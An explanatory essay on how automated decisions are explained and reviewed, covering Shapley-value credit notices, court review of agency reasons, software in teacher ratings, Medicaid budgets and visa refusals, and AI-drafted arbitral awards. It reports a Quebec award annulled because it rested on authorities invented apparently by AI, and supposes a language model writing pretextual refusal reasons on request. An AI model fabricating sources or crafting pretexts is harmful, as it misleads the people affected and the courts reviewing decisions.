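A learned system may have no fixed table of points that shows the shortfalls. Many lenders' tools instead use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the factors, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's.

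Call the set of all factors N and the number of factors n. For any group of factors S, let v(S) be the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's values. The contribution of factor i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when factor i switches from the reference value to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the fraction of all switching orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The Shapley value of a factor is therefore its average effect over all the orders in which the factors could switch.

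The contributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. For a simple points table, they equal the shortfalls, which are 20, 5 and 0 against the average applicant who just passed, or 5, 20 and −10 against the average of all applicants. The lender still has to choose a comparison group when using a more sophisticated formula.

The formula also discards information about how factors work together. Take an applicant with two adverse factors, A and B, and a reference applicant with neither. One lender refuses only if both factors are present, and another refuses if either is. Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

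| Adverse factors present | Refuse only if both | Refuse if either |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

Two factors have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. Under the "both" rule, whichever factor comes second causes the refusal, so A contributes 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, an average of one half. Under the "either" rule, whichever comes first causes the refusal, so A contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which also averages one half. B also gets one half under both rules.

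The two lenders would send identical notices, but if the applicant gets rid of A, the first lender approves the loan and the second still refuses it. The Shapley values are calculated correctly in both cases. They divide up the difference in the score, but an applicant usually wants to know what would change the decision.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this affects which reasons appear. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Past missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported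 how much credit the applicant was using, the applicant would have no reason, based on the notice, to check that entry.

A lender could instead rank factors by what happens when it corrects each one separately. That would fix this example but fail under the "either" rule, where correcting A or B alone changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues do not claim to have a rule that handles both cases. An easier remedy for their own example is to give all four reasons. The commentary allows that, but listing every reason would not help with a model that has hundreds of inputs.

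### The 2023 evaluation of explanation tools

FinRegLab, a US non-profit, and researchers from Stanford published a large comparison of explanation tools, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023). The researchers used real credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They built four credit models, from a logistic regression with few inputs to a neural network with hundreds, and some of the participating companies added their own. They selected 3,000 applicants to whom one of the more complex models gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their tools to name four drivers of each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

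Most of the tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. The others used LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs for cases similar to one applicant's and uses that model to estimate the importance of each input.

Nobody knew the true drivers of each refusal, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four drivers and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it often did, something other than the four drivers must have mattered. In the second, they changed the four drivers in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk fell below the approval line. They also ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs. The SHAP figures below are averages for the tools that ranked inputs by how much they raised the predicted risk.

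| | Matched applicants whom the model accepts | Refused applicants who qualify after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Complex models, SHAP | 4% | 13% |
| Complex models, LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Complex models, random inputs | 33% | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, random inputs | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP did much better than LIME, which was barely better than chance. Some changes that should have helped applicants, based on LIME's explanations, increased their predicted risk instead. On the logistic regression, LIME did well and beat SHAP on the second test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's linear approximation suits a simple model.

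Tools set to rank inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values did worse than those set to count only effects that hurt the applicant. Absolute size ignores direction, so an input that helped the applicant can be listed as a reason for refusing them.

When a complex model refused an applicant, it nearly always refused people who matched that applicant on the four SHAP drivers. But improving those drivers reversed the refusal for at most 15% of applicants, even with the best tool. The "either" rule would produce this pattern, because either factor alone is enough for a refusal, so removing one leaves the other in place. The researchers offer more ordinary explanations. With hundreds of inputs, each has a small effect, and many of these applicants were far from the approval line. Related inputs also move together, so an applicant who matches on four of them probably matches on others, but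 the second test changed only those four.

The researchers could not test how lenders turn drivers into the reason codes in a notice, because the credit bureau required them to hide the names of some inputs. They found that good tools often disagreed only about fine distinctions, such as whether to identify mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late as the driver. Much of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped such inputs. A reason code like "mortgage delinquency" also groups them, which may make notices more stable than the tools' raw output.

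### Newer tests

Lenders refit their models regularly, which could change the reasons given to an applicant even if the applicant's file stayed the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examines this problem for a model of credit card default. It measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

A high Kendall's W can still hide a change that matters to the applicant. In the loan example, the factors rank as payment history, debt and account age with one comparison group, and as debt, payment history and account age with the other. Kendall's W for these two rankings is 0.75, which sounds like good agreement, but a lender that gives only the top reason would give a different one for each group. Stability also doesn't measure accuracy, since a tool can return the same wrong factor after every refit.

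Shanklin and colleagues prove that two tests of whether an explanation is faithful can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One common test checks whether the factors named in the explanation are enough on their own to produce the result. The other removes those factors and checks whether the result goes away. A notice that names only A fails the first test and passes the second under the "both" rule, but passes the first and fails the second under the "either" rule. An auditor who reports that a tool is "faithful" therefore has to say which test it passed.

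They also show that the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Shapley values, amounts to choosing one such test. That choice needs justification. It has the advantage of avoiding double counting, but Regulation B does not require lenders to divide responsibility for a score among the factors.

### The argument over short lists

Lenders can cite the CFPB's view that long lists do not help applicants. Grouping inputs under a few headings also predates machine learning, since lenders already do it with logistic regression. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) presents Shapley values as a possible way to give declined applicants a clear, concise explanation based on data.

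Knight (2024) argues for light regulation. Newer systems may use a very large and changing set of factors, some with no intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Knight warns that lenders may give up these systems if they have to comply with the existing rules, with little benefit to consumers.

The point about unintuitive factors is weak because, as the CFPB's car example shows, a lender may use such a factor as long as it discloses it. The point about the number of factors is much stronger. The duty to give principal reasons is based on the assumption that a refusal has a few main reasons. If hundreds of inputs each contribute a little, a lender can comply in good faith and still send a list that accounts for only a small part of the decision.

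Blattner and Spiess ask how much information a lender loses when it reduces up to 10,000 inputs to four codes, though they do not think this is an argument against complex models. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work that found that ambiguity in such explanations lets companies choose ones that are hard to contest. Some explanation tools can also be deliberately manipulated.

Giving applicants their data would meet part of the objection without lengthening the list of reasons. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. An applicant could then find the misreported credit use that the two-reason notice left out. Colorado has since adopted rules under the law, which extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to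 *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### What an examiner can check

An examiner who has only the notice can check its form, such as whether it is in writing, states the action taken, and contains the required statement about discrimination. This includes whether the lender gives specific reasons, such as "level of debt", rather than just saying that the score was too low. With the date of the application, the examiner can also check whether the lender met the 30-day limit.

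The examiner cannot tell from a justification's wording whether the stated reason was the real one. An acceptable phrase may also hide an unacceptable criterion. "Rental history", for example, would look proper in a notice, but PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

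Bank examiners can usually get more information than the notice provides. According to LexBlog, a special edition of the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* covered the methods lenders use to derive notices from machine learning models. PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

If the lender discloses its points table, the borrower's points and the averages for its comparison group, an examiner can redo the whole selection in a minute. The borrower's total is 140, which leads to refusal, and debt is the first reason listed only if the lender compared the borrower with all applicants. For a learned system, the examiner needs the version of the model that made the decision, the reference applicant and the settings of the explanation tool. Rerunning the tool shows whether the notice matches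 its output. The examiner must also change the factors one at a time and then together to find out whether the lender's rule is closer to "both" or to "either".

Other applicants' files would show whether this lender compares every applicant with the full applicant pool or changes the comparison group to avoid mentioning a particular factor.

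## How courts review the stated reasons of public authorities

Judges who review a government decision usually rely on the reasons the authority gave and the file it had at the time, whereas bank examiners can ask a lender to rerun its model. Courts developed their methods to review human officials, and now apply them to decisions about jobs, benefits and visas that depend partly on software.

### What US courts ask of federal agencies

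The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs US federal agencies, requires an agency that denies a written application to send prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" (5 U.S.C. 555(e)). The agency can omit the statement if it is only confirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. According to the revision notes on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, "brief" replaced "simple" in an older version.

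An applicant who sues usually has to show that the decision was arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court gave the standard list of defects in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A decision fails if:

- the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- it ignored an important part of the problem;
- its explanation contradicts the evidence it had; or
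- the explanation is too implausible to reflect expertise or a difference of opinion.

In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed the federal road safety agency's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could detach, so the agency expected the rule to bring little benefit. The Court set the repeal aside, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Judges could find that omission by reading the explanation alongside the agency's file, but they could not have found an improper factor that the agency relied on and never mentioned.

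An agency's lawyers cannot defend its decision in court with reasons the agency did not give. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission had relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the decision. The Commission's lawyers then defended the decision by citing its experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider that argument because the Commission had not used it, and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

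Judges also normally consider only the record the agency had before it. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal banking regulator refused to let applicants open a bank, writing that it could not reach a favourable conclusion on the need for one. The Supreme Court called the explanation curt but accepted that it gave the deciding reason. The lower court had to compare that reason with the existing record, without holding a new trial.

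Courts rarely question officials about how they actually reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court compared this to questioning a judge about a judgment, which is not allowed. Later cases allow officials to be questioned when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

### The census question

The US Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how much evidence that exception can require. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

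This explanation passed when judged by its text and the evidence on the policy. Courthouse News quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's finding that Ross had weighed the risks and benefits and "articulated a satisfactory explanation". Ross could choose between reasonable policies, even though government experts had predicted that many immigrants would not respond.

The explanation failed because other documents contradicted it. During the litigation, the government had added more than 12,000 pages to the record, including internal emails, and the trial judge had allowed lawyers to question senior officials. This evidence showed that Ross had wanted the citizenship question from the start of his tenure. His staff had looked for another department to request it, and had approached Homeland Security before the Justice Department agreed. Roberts concluded that the voting-rights rationale was the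 only stated reason and "seems to have been contrived", in a passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019). The Court sent the decision back, and the administration soon dropped the question.

Roberts distinguished this from the ordinary case in which an agency has both stated and unstated reasons. A decision may therefore survive review if the official gives one genuine reason and conceals another. Four justices would not have gone even this far. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito, which denies that federal judges may ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his real reasons".

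The states and advocacy groups that challenged the census question had the money to pursue 12,000 pages of internal documents. Someone refused a routine permit will seldom obtain that much material. The emails in the census case existed because people had to persuade one another in writing, and an official working alone with a drafting program might leave no such record.

### Brief reasons in England and Canada

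English and Canadian courts also accept short reasons. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning inspector had allowed a Romany woman in very poor health to keep her mobile home on protected land. The council complained that the inspector had not properly explained the decision. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored the permission after a lower court had overturned it.

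Lord Brown's judgment in that case is the usual English statement of the test. A reader must be able to understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed issues. The reasons can be brief, with as much detail as the issues need. A court will intervene if the reasons raise a substantial doubt about whether the authority misunderstood the law or overlooked something important, but it should not be quick to infer such an error. The poor explanation must also have caused the challenger real prejudice.

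The Supreme Court of Canada set out its current approach in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), after an official cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Judges start with the official's reasons and ask whether the decision is transparent, intelligible and justified. They look for a rational chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law, but don't demand perfection. They can read short reasons in light of the file, which may show what a phrase referred to. But, as under *Chenery*, they cannot supply analysis that the official left out.

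These tests work well for checking whether the reasons give enough information, match the record and support the outcome, which are the first three of the five questions. A judge who can see a sensible line of reasoning from the file to the decision generally assumes that the official followed it.

### Houston's teacher scores

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to state and local authorities, so people challenging them often rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process. It requires a fair chance to contest the loss of something they are entitled to, such as a secure job or a benefit. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. These lawsuits can also reveal more about the system than ordinary review does, because claimants can question officials under oath and call experts.

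An early case involving software was *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), in the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Houston's schools paid SAS, a software company, to rate teachers by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. In simplified terms, SAS subtracted the state average from the average progress of a teacher's pupils, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

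If a teacher's pupils progressed 3 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's score would be −2.00, just inside the second-lowest category. A data-entry mistake that increased the shortfall to 3.1 points would lower the score to −2.07 and put the teacher in the lowest category. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and set a target of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

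Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. They could not see the code or all the test data. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that any teacher who tried to reproduce one would fail. The teachers' expert could not reproduce one either, even with much more access to the code. Correcting one score also meant rerunning the calculation for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. The district gave the cost of this as one reason not to correct mistakes promptly.

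Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who were dismissed over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers had been entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith held that teachers needed a comparable chance to check their scores. The district could not dismiss teachers based on scores calculated by a secret method, although SAS could keep its trade secrets.

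Under the judge's narrow definition, a score was accurate if SAS had followed its own method correctly, using the right data and working software. The teachers also argued that the scores were an irrational measure of good teaching, but they lost on that point. One of their experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results, and the judge held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". A teacher could therefore insist on checking the calculation, but had no constitutional right to a better way of measuring teaching.

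The ruling allowed the checking claim to go to trial, but no trial took place. The parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said the settlement ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston teachers because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

### Idaho's care budgets

The budgeting software in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case in the US District Court for the District of Idaho, was much easier to follow. Idaho used it to limit what Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, would spend on care for adults with developmental disabilities who lived outside institutions. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and the software added or subtracted a fixed sum for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the budget started at $24,476.75. The software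 subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

In July 2011 the state changed the program's starting amount, factors and weights, according to the legal research service Midpage, but its notices gave only the new total. People still could not tell why their budgets had fallen. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that the notices were inadequate. If K.C.'s needs had stayed the same and the state had reduced what it paid for them, a complete list of her answers would not explain the cut. She would also need the old and new weights.

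By 2016 the state was on its third draft notice, which included a box for the assessor to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's needs. Judge B. Lynn Winmill accepted that it would be enough to say the assessor had seen someone's language and ability to dress improve. But an assessor who relied on another person's comments could tick the same box without mentioning those comments, leaving the claimant with nothing to challenge. The judge rejected the draft and suggested a separate box for verified changes, with a compulsory explanation. Both sides agreed that the state did not have to attach its evidence, so the notice could remain short.

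The claimants' lawyers had also questioned the state's analyst about how the state built the program. The state began with 3,512 past records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Others had identity numbers that matched nobody or implausible figures, including an individual budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The judge put the loss at 66%, which is roughly right if the loss is counted from the records left after the first discard.

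State staff estimated that the program set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of people, but the state had never tested how many budgets were insufficient. When the state still allowed staff to reconsider budgets, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. People who asked for reconsideration probably had unusually low budgets, so 62% is not the overall error rate, but such a high share of increases made the quality of the appeal process very important.

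That process was poor. Managers would raise a budget only for "health and safety", which the state had not defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Much of the budget calculation depended on scores in a copyrighted assessment booklet. Claimants could look at their own answers but could not copy the booklet or use it at a hearing. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and the judge saw no way for claimants to prove a scoring error without the booklet.

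The judge held that the program's unreliability and the weak appeal process both violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to improve and regularly test the program, define "health and safety", let claimants use the scoring material and find each claimant a suitable representative. The state later considered a replacement assessment whose publisher kept its manual from Medicaid recipients. In 2023 another judge in the case ruled that the state could not bar claimants from the manual throughout the process, according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023), whose lawyers represented them.

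The Idaho court was more willing than the Houston court to criticise the system itself. It had unusually good evidence for doing so, because the state's own staff accepted that hundreds of budgets were probably too low, but none of this evidence was in the notices.

### Visa refusals and the Chinook software

Canadian judges have reviewed many brief visa refusals that officers prepared with Chinook, an Excel-based program. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) cites the immigration department's statement that Chinook does not use artificial intelligence or recommend decisions. The program displays applicants' information in columns and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can edit. The cases show how judges treat reasons that are easy to produce in bulk, although they don't test a machine-learning system.

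In *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada set aside an officer's refusal to let an Iranian woman study management in Canada. She had a background in chemical engineering and had run a production business until it closed during the pandemic. Her application explained which skills she lacked and how the course would help her start again. The officer replied that the course was not a logical progression and doubted that she would leave Canada afterwards. Justice Battista compared these reasons with her study plan and found that the officer had not explained why this detailed evidence was unconvincing.

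She argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's judgment, but the judge rejected this as speculative. He also kept the usual presumption that officers consider all the evidence, which an applicant can rebut by showing that the reasons ignore something important.

The department had not kept the material that Chinook produced. The applicants said the missing items included working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheets, according to CILA, an association of immigration lawyers. Justice Battista decided that he did not need them because the application and the reasons were enough to show the mismatch. As Karas and Asadi note, he also cautioned that systematically deleting such material might not be best practice, especially where there were risk indicators. An applicant with a weaker study plan who was refused because of a risk flag could not have won in the same way. According to the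 blog Administrative Law Matters, the ruling entitles people to know "not much at all" about the technology.

In *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court of Canada reviewed an officer's refusal to let a Pakistani entrepreneur visit Canada to explore opening an education business. The officer gave four sentences of reasons and discussed the entrepreneur's plans in only one, where he or she called the business purpose "insufficiently substantiated". The entrepreneur had submitted financial documents and a letter about the school he managed. Justice Thorne set the refusal aside because nothing showed how the officer had reached this conclusion from the evidence.

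The government's lawyer suggested that the officer had wanted documents about the planned meetings and market research. The judge agreed that this might have been a valid reason, but the officer had not given it. The applicant had also claimed that Chinook alone made the decision, pointing to three file entries with the same time stamp, 4:47:48 pm. The judge said there was no evidence for this, and the file identified the officer by number.

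In *Juarez Lopez v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), the Federal Court of Canada accepted three sentences as sufficient reasons for refusing a Mexican woman's application to study. She had two degrees and worked in logistics, and she wanted to take a diploma in personal fitness training. The officer wrote that the plan did not fit her studies and work, set out no clear career path and would cost her a great deal when she already had a higher qualification. She had written of a passion for fitness and a plan to open a fitness centre with her father, but had given little detail, and Justice Grammond found that the officer could reasonably reject this explanation. The reasons had the same time stamp as the entry recording the use of Chinook, the immigration department's processing software, but he held that this did not show how long the officer had spent on the application.

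The Federal Court has continued to review visa refusals case by case in 2026. It set refusals aside in *Farajollahi v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026) in March and *Barikder v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026) in April. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that in *Bista*, another 2026 case, the court again refused to let the minister's lawyers supply the officer's reasons. But *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that the court rejected an entrepreneur's claims of inadequate reasons and "mass refusal". Outcomes can be hard to predict even on similar facts. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court upholds denial of temporary visa for Ontario trip* describes a man who, like Ilyas, wanted to look for business opportunities and had submitted financial documents, but in his case the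 judge found that the officer's brief reasons did convey a rational chain of analysis.

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, updated in June 2025, covers more sophisticated systems. It requires most federal bodies to tell people in advance about an automated system, explain how and why it reached a decision, and document the decision. According to Mondaq, the directive is not legally binding, but a court could count a breach against a decision.

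### Do these rules suit automated decisions?

The US legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing law can largely accommodate machine-learning systems. Courts have never required officials to reveal their mental processes, and they defer to agencies on technical matters. An agency could therefore justify using a system by explaining what it designed the system to achieve, what data it used and how it tested the results. It would not have to trace how the system weighed every fact in every case.

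Part of Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits the cases well. The Idaho judge wanted the state to test the budgeting program, not to give a different kind of explanation of it. Coglianese and Lehr would expect much the same of a responsible agency. The Houston judge accepted that a government could rationally use a rough measure.

But a teacher cannot tell from good average results whether SAS used the right test scores for her, nor can a disabled person tell whether they are among the 15% with too little money. The argument is stronger for general choices, such as which restaurants to inspect first, than for a decision to take away someone's job or care.

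The comparison with human minds is also weaker than it seems. Judges avoid examining officials' thoughts partly because questioning officials is intrusive and disrupts their work. Rerunning a stored model with one fact changed causes neither problem. If an agency has kept the model and the inputs, a court has less reason to accept a plausible account of what might have happened.

Critics can argue the opposite, that these rules will fail because a learned system can produce acceptable reasons for almost any outcome. *Chenery* stops lawyers from improving the reasons after the decision, but an official can still decide to refuse, ask a language model for the best available justification and sign the result a minute later. If the officer in *Ilyas* had used such a tool, the refusal could have cited the missing market-research documents, which the judge said might be a valid reason.

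The usual reply is that reasons still have to fit the evidence. In both *Mehrara* and *Juarez Lopez*, officers gave much the same reason for refusal, an illogical progression of studies. The court rejected that reason when the applicant's plan was detailed and accepted it when the plan was vague, so a stock phrase could not justify both refusals. A judge who checked the file would also easily catch a fact invented by a language model.

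This reply is strongest against crude templates. A capable drafting tool would have produced a point-by-point response to Mehrara's study plan, and it could probably also have produced a respectable approval. Where the evidence reasonably supports either result, judges will uphold either one, as they do for human officials. But a detailed response used to give them some reassurance, because an official had to read a study plan to answer every point in it.

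A challenger would need outside evidence to show that such a justification was a pretext. If an agency's software had logged an instruction to draft a refusal before anyone opened the application, a judge could use that log much as the Supreme Court used the Commerce Department's emails. In *Mehrara*, Canada's immigration department had not kept even the spreadsheets.

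## How courts review arbitral awards drafted with AI

When the losing side in an arbitration asks a judge to set the award aside, the judge usually cannot check whether the arbitrator's reasons make sense in light of the file, as a judge reviewing a visa refusal can. The parties chose a private decision-maker to get a quick and final result, and courts hold them to that choice unless the process went badly wrong.

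### The four grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act

Most commercial arbitration in the United States falls under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925. The winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable like a judgment. The loser can ask for vacatur, a court order setting the award aside. Section 10 of the Act allows this on four grounds:

1. someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or "undue means";
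2. an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt;
3. the arbitrators refused to postpone a hearing despite good cause, refused to hear relevant evidence, or misbehaved in some other way that harmed a party's rights;
4. the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

None of these grounds covers an ordinary mistake. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company Mattel had agreed to arbitrate who should pay to clean up a contaminated site. Their agreement let a court correct the arbitrator's legal errors and reject findings that lacked evidence. The US Supreme Court held that the Act's list of grounds is exclusive, so parties cannot add to it by contract. A separate section of the Act lets courts correct slips such as an obvious miscalculation. The Court left open whether parties could get broader review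 under state law.

Some courts also set aside awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, which roughly means the arbitrator knew the rule and ignored it. This is very hard to prove. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a 2025 case between a loan officer and her former employer, a mortgage company. The appeals court accepted that the arbitrator had made a clear factual error but upheld the award because the error was not critical, obvious or intentional enough.

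Defenders of such narrow review usually argue that without it, arbitration would become an expensive first round of litigation. The parties accept the risk of an uncorrected mistake in return for finality. But they agreed to this with human arbitrators in mind, and few can have considered which mistakes software might introduce.

### How much a reasoned award has to say

The FAA does not require arbitrators to give reasons, but the parties can ask for them. Suppose a builder claims $40,000 for unpaid work, and the owner says it will cost $15,000 to repair a leaking roof. In a bare award, the arbitrator would state only that the owner must pay $25,000. In a reasoned award, the arbitrator might add that the builder finished the work, but an engineer's report showed that poor installation caused the leak. In the fullest form, an award with findings of fact and conclusions of law, the arbitrator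 would discuss the evidence on each disputed fact and the legal rules that apply.

An arbitrator who promises a reasoned award but issues one without reasons may have exceeded her powers. A court can therefore check whether an award contains enough explanation, but not whether it is right.

A reasoned award requires little explanation. In *Cat Charter v. Schurtenberger* (2011), customers won an arbitration claim against a yacht builder, but a trial judge set the award aside because the arbitrators had said little more than that the customers had proved their case by the greater weight of the evidence. A federal appeals court restored the award, describing a reasoned award as something more than a bare result and less than full findings. Much of the dispute turned on whose witnesses to believe, so the parties could tell even from that stock phrase that the arbitrators had believed the customers.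 The parties could have asked for full findings if they wanted more.

Another appeals court gave a slightly more demanding definition of a reasoned award in *Leeward v. American University of Antigua* (2016), a dispute over the construction of a medical school. The court said such an award must contain the arbitrators' basic reasoning on the central issues but need not address every argument or explain every item of damages.

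Neither court required arbitrators to cite legal authorities. A language model could easily write three paragraphs on the leaking roof that satisfied both tests. If an arbitrator signed them without reading them, a court judging only from the text would conclude that the arbitrator had given a reasoned award.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, has offered a process for some construction disputes in which software drafts the award. In its launch announcement, AAA-ICDR (2025), the association limited the "AI arbitrator" to two-party disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must opt in.

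The builder and the owner would first send in their arguments and documents. The software then summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. If the software put the roof repair at $1,500 instead of $15,000, the owner could correct it before anyone decided the case. Next, the software drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

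The association trained the software on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026), a Boston lawyer, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500 and quotes the association's assurance that the result "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's."

The parties' check improves on ordinary arbitration, in which they may not learn that the arbitrator misunderstood them until they read the award. But it covers only what each side said, not how the software weighs it. The owner can confirm that the summary mentions the engineer's report without learning whether the software will give more weight to the builder's photographs. The final award may also look the same whether the arbitrator spent two days on the draft or ten minutes, so a lot depends on how carefully people check AI drafts.

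The association promotes the system as fast and efficient, but its announcement contains no savings figures, number of cases or test results. The association says only that starting with a narrow group of cases let it validate the system's accuracy. A useful independent test would have experienced arbitrators decide the same files without seeing the draft, then compare the outcomes. It would be worth running before the association extends the system to other industries and larger claims, as it plans to. The association also expects to add disputes with several parties and cross-border elements.

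### Five authorities that did not exist

In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because the arbitrator had relied entirely on invented authorities. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court had set aside an AI-drafted award.

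Osman, which runs a care home in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for places it had kept available before its first resident arrived. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. An agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute. By the authority's count, that period ended on 1 February 2022, but ARIHQ did not give notice until 1 August 2024.

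The authority asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim as late. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day limit was invalid because Quebec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and does not let them agree on a different limitation period. After a half-day hearing, Jeanniot dismissed the claim. He treated the deadline as a valid forfeiture clause, meaning a party who misses it loses the right to claim.

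Jeanniot himself relied only on an article by a legal scholar, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. Other cases appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Nobody could find the article, and the three judgments and the earlier award did not exist. The reference numbers for the judgments belonged to unrelated cases. A reference resembling the one for the earlier award led to a real labour tribunal decision about a 30-day limit, but that limit was set by statute, and Jeanniot had cited the award as an example of a limit set by contract.

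Quebec judges also may annul an award only on a closed list of grounds, and they may not review the merits. Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award was contrary to public policy. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because the outcome itself must conflict with fundamental principles, and an arbitrator's mistake about the law is not enough, even when the law is mandatory. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause giving a contractor 120 days to notify a claim, so a 90-day notice period could hardly be outrageous.

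Sheehan did not accept all of Jeanniot's reasoning, however. Forfeiture generally has to come from legislation, and he held that this deadline was not a forfeiture period. The invented cases therefore supported a classification that he considered wrong, but that error did not allow him to overturn the outcome.

The second argument succeeded, which was that Jeanniot had not followed the arbitration procedure. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten people and were entitled to his decision. Quebec courts value writing reasons because a decision-maker who tries to defend a first impression sometimes discovers that it is wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so that an award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan concluded that arbitrators may use assistants, clerks and research tools but may not hand over responsibility for the decision.

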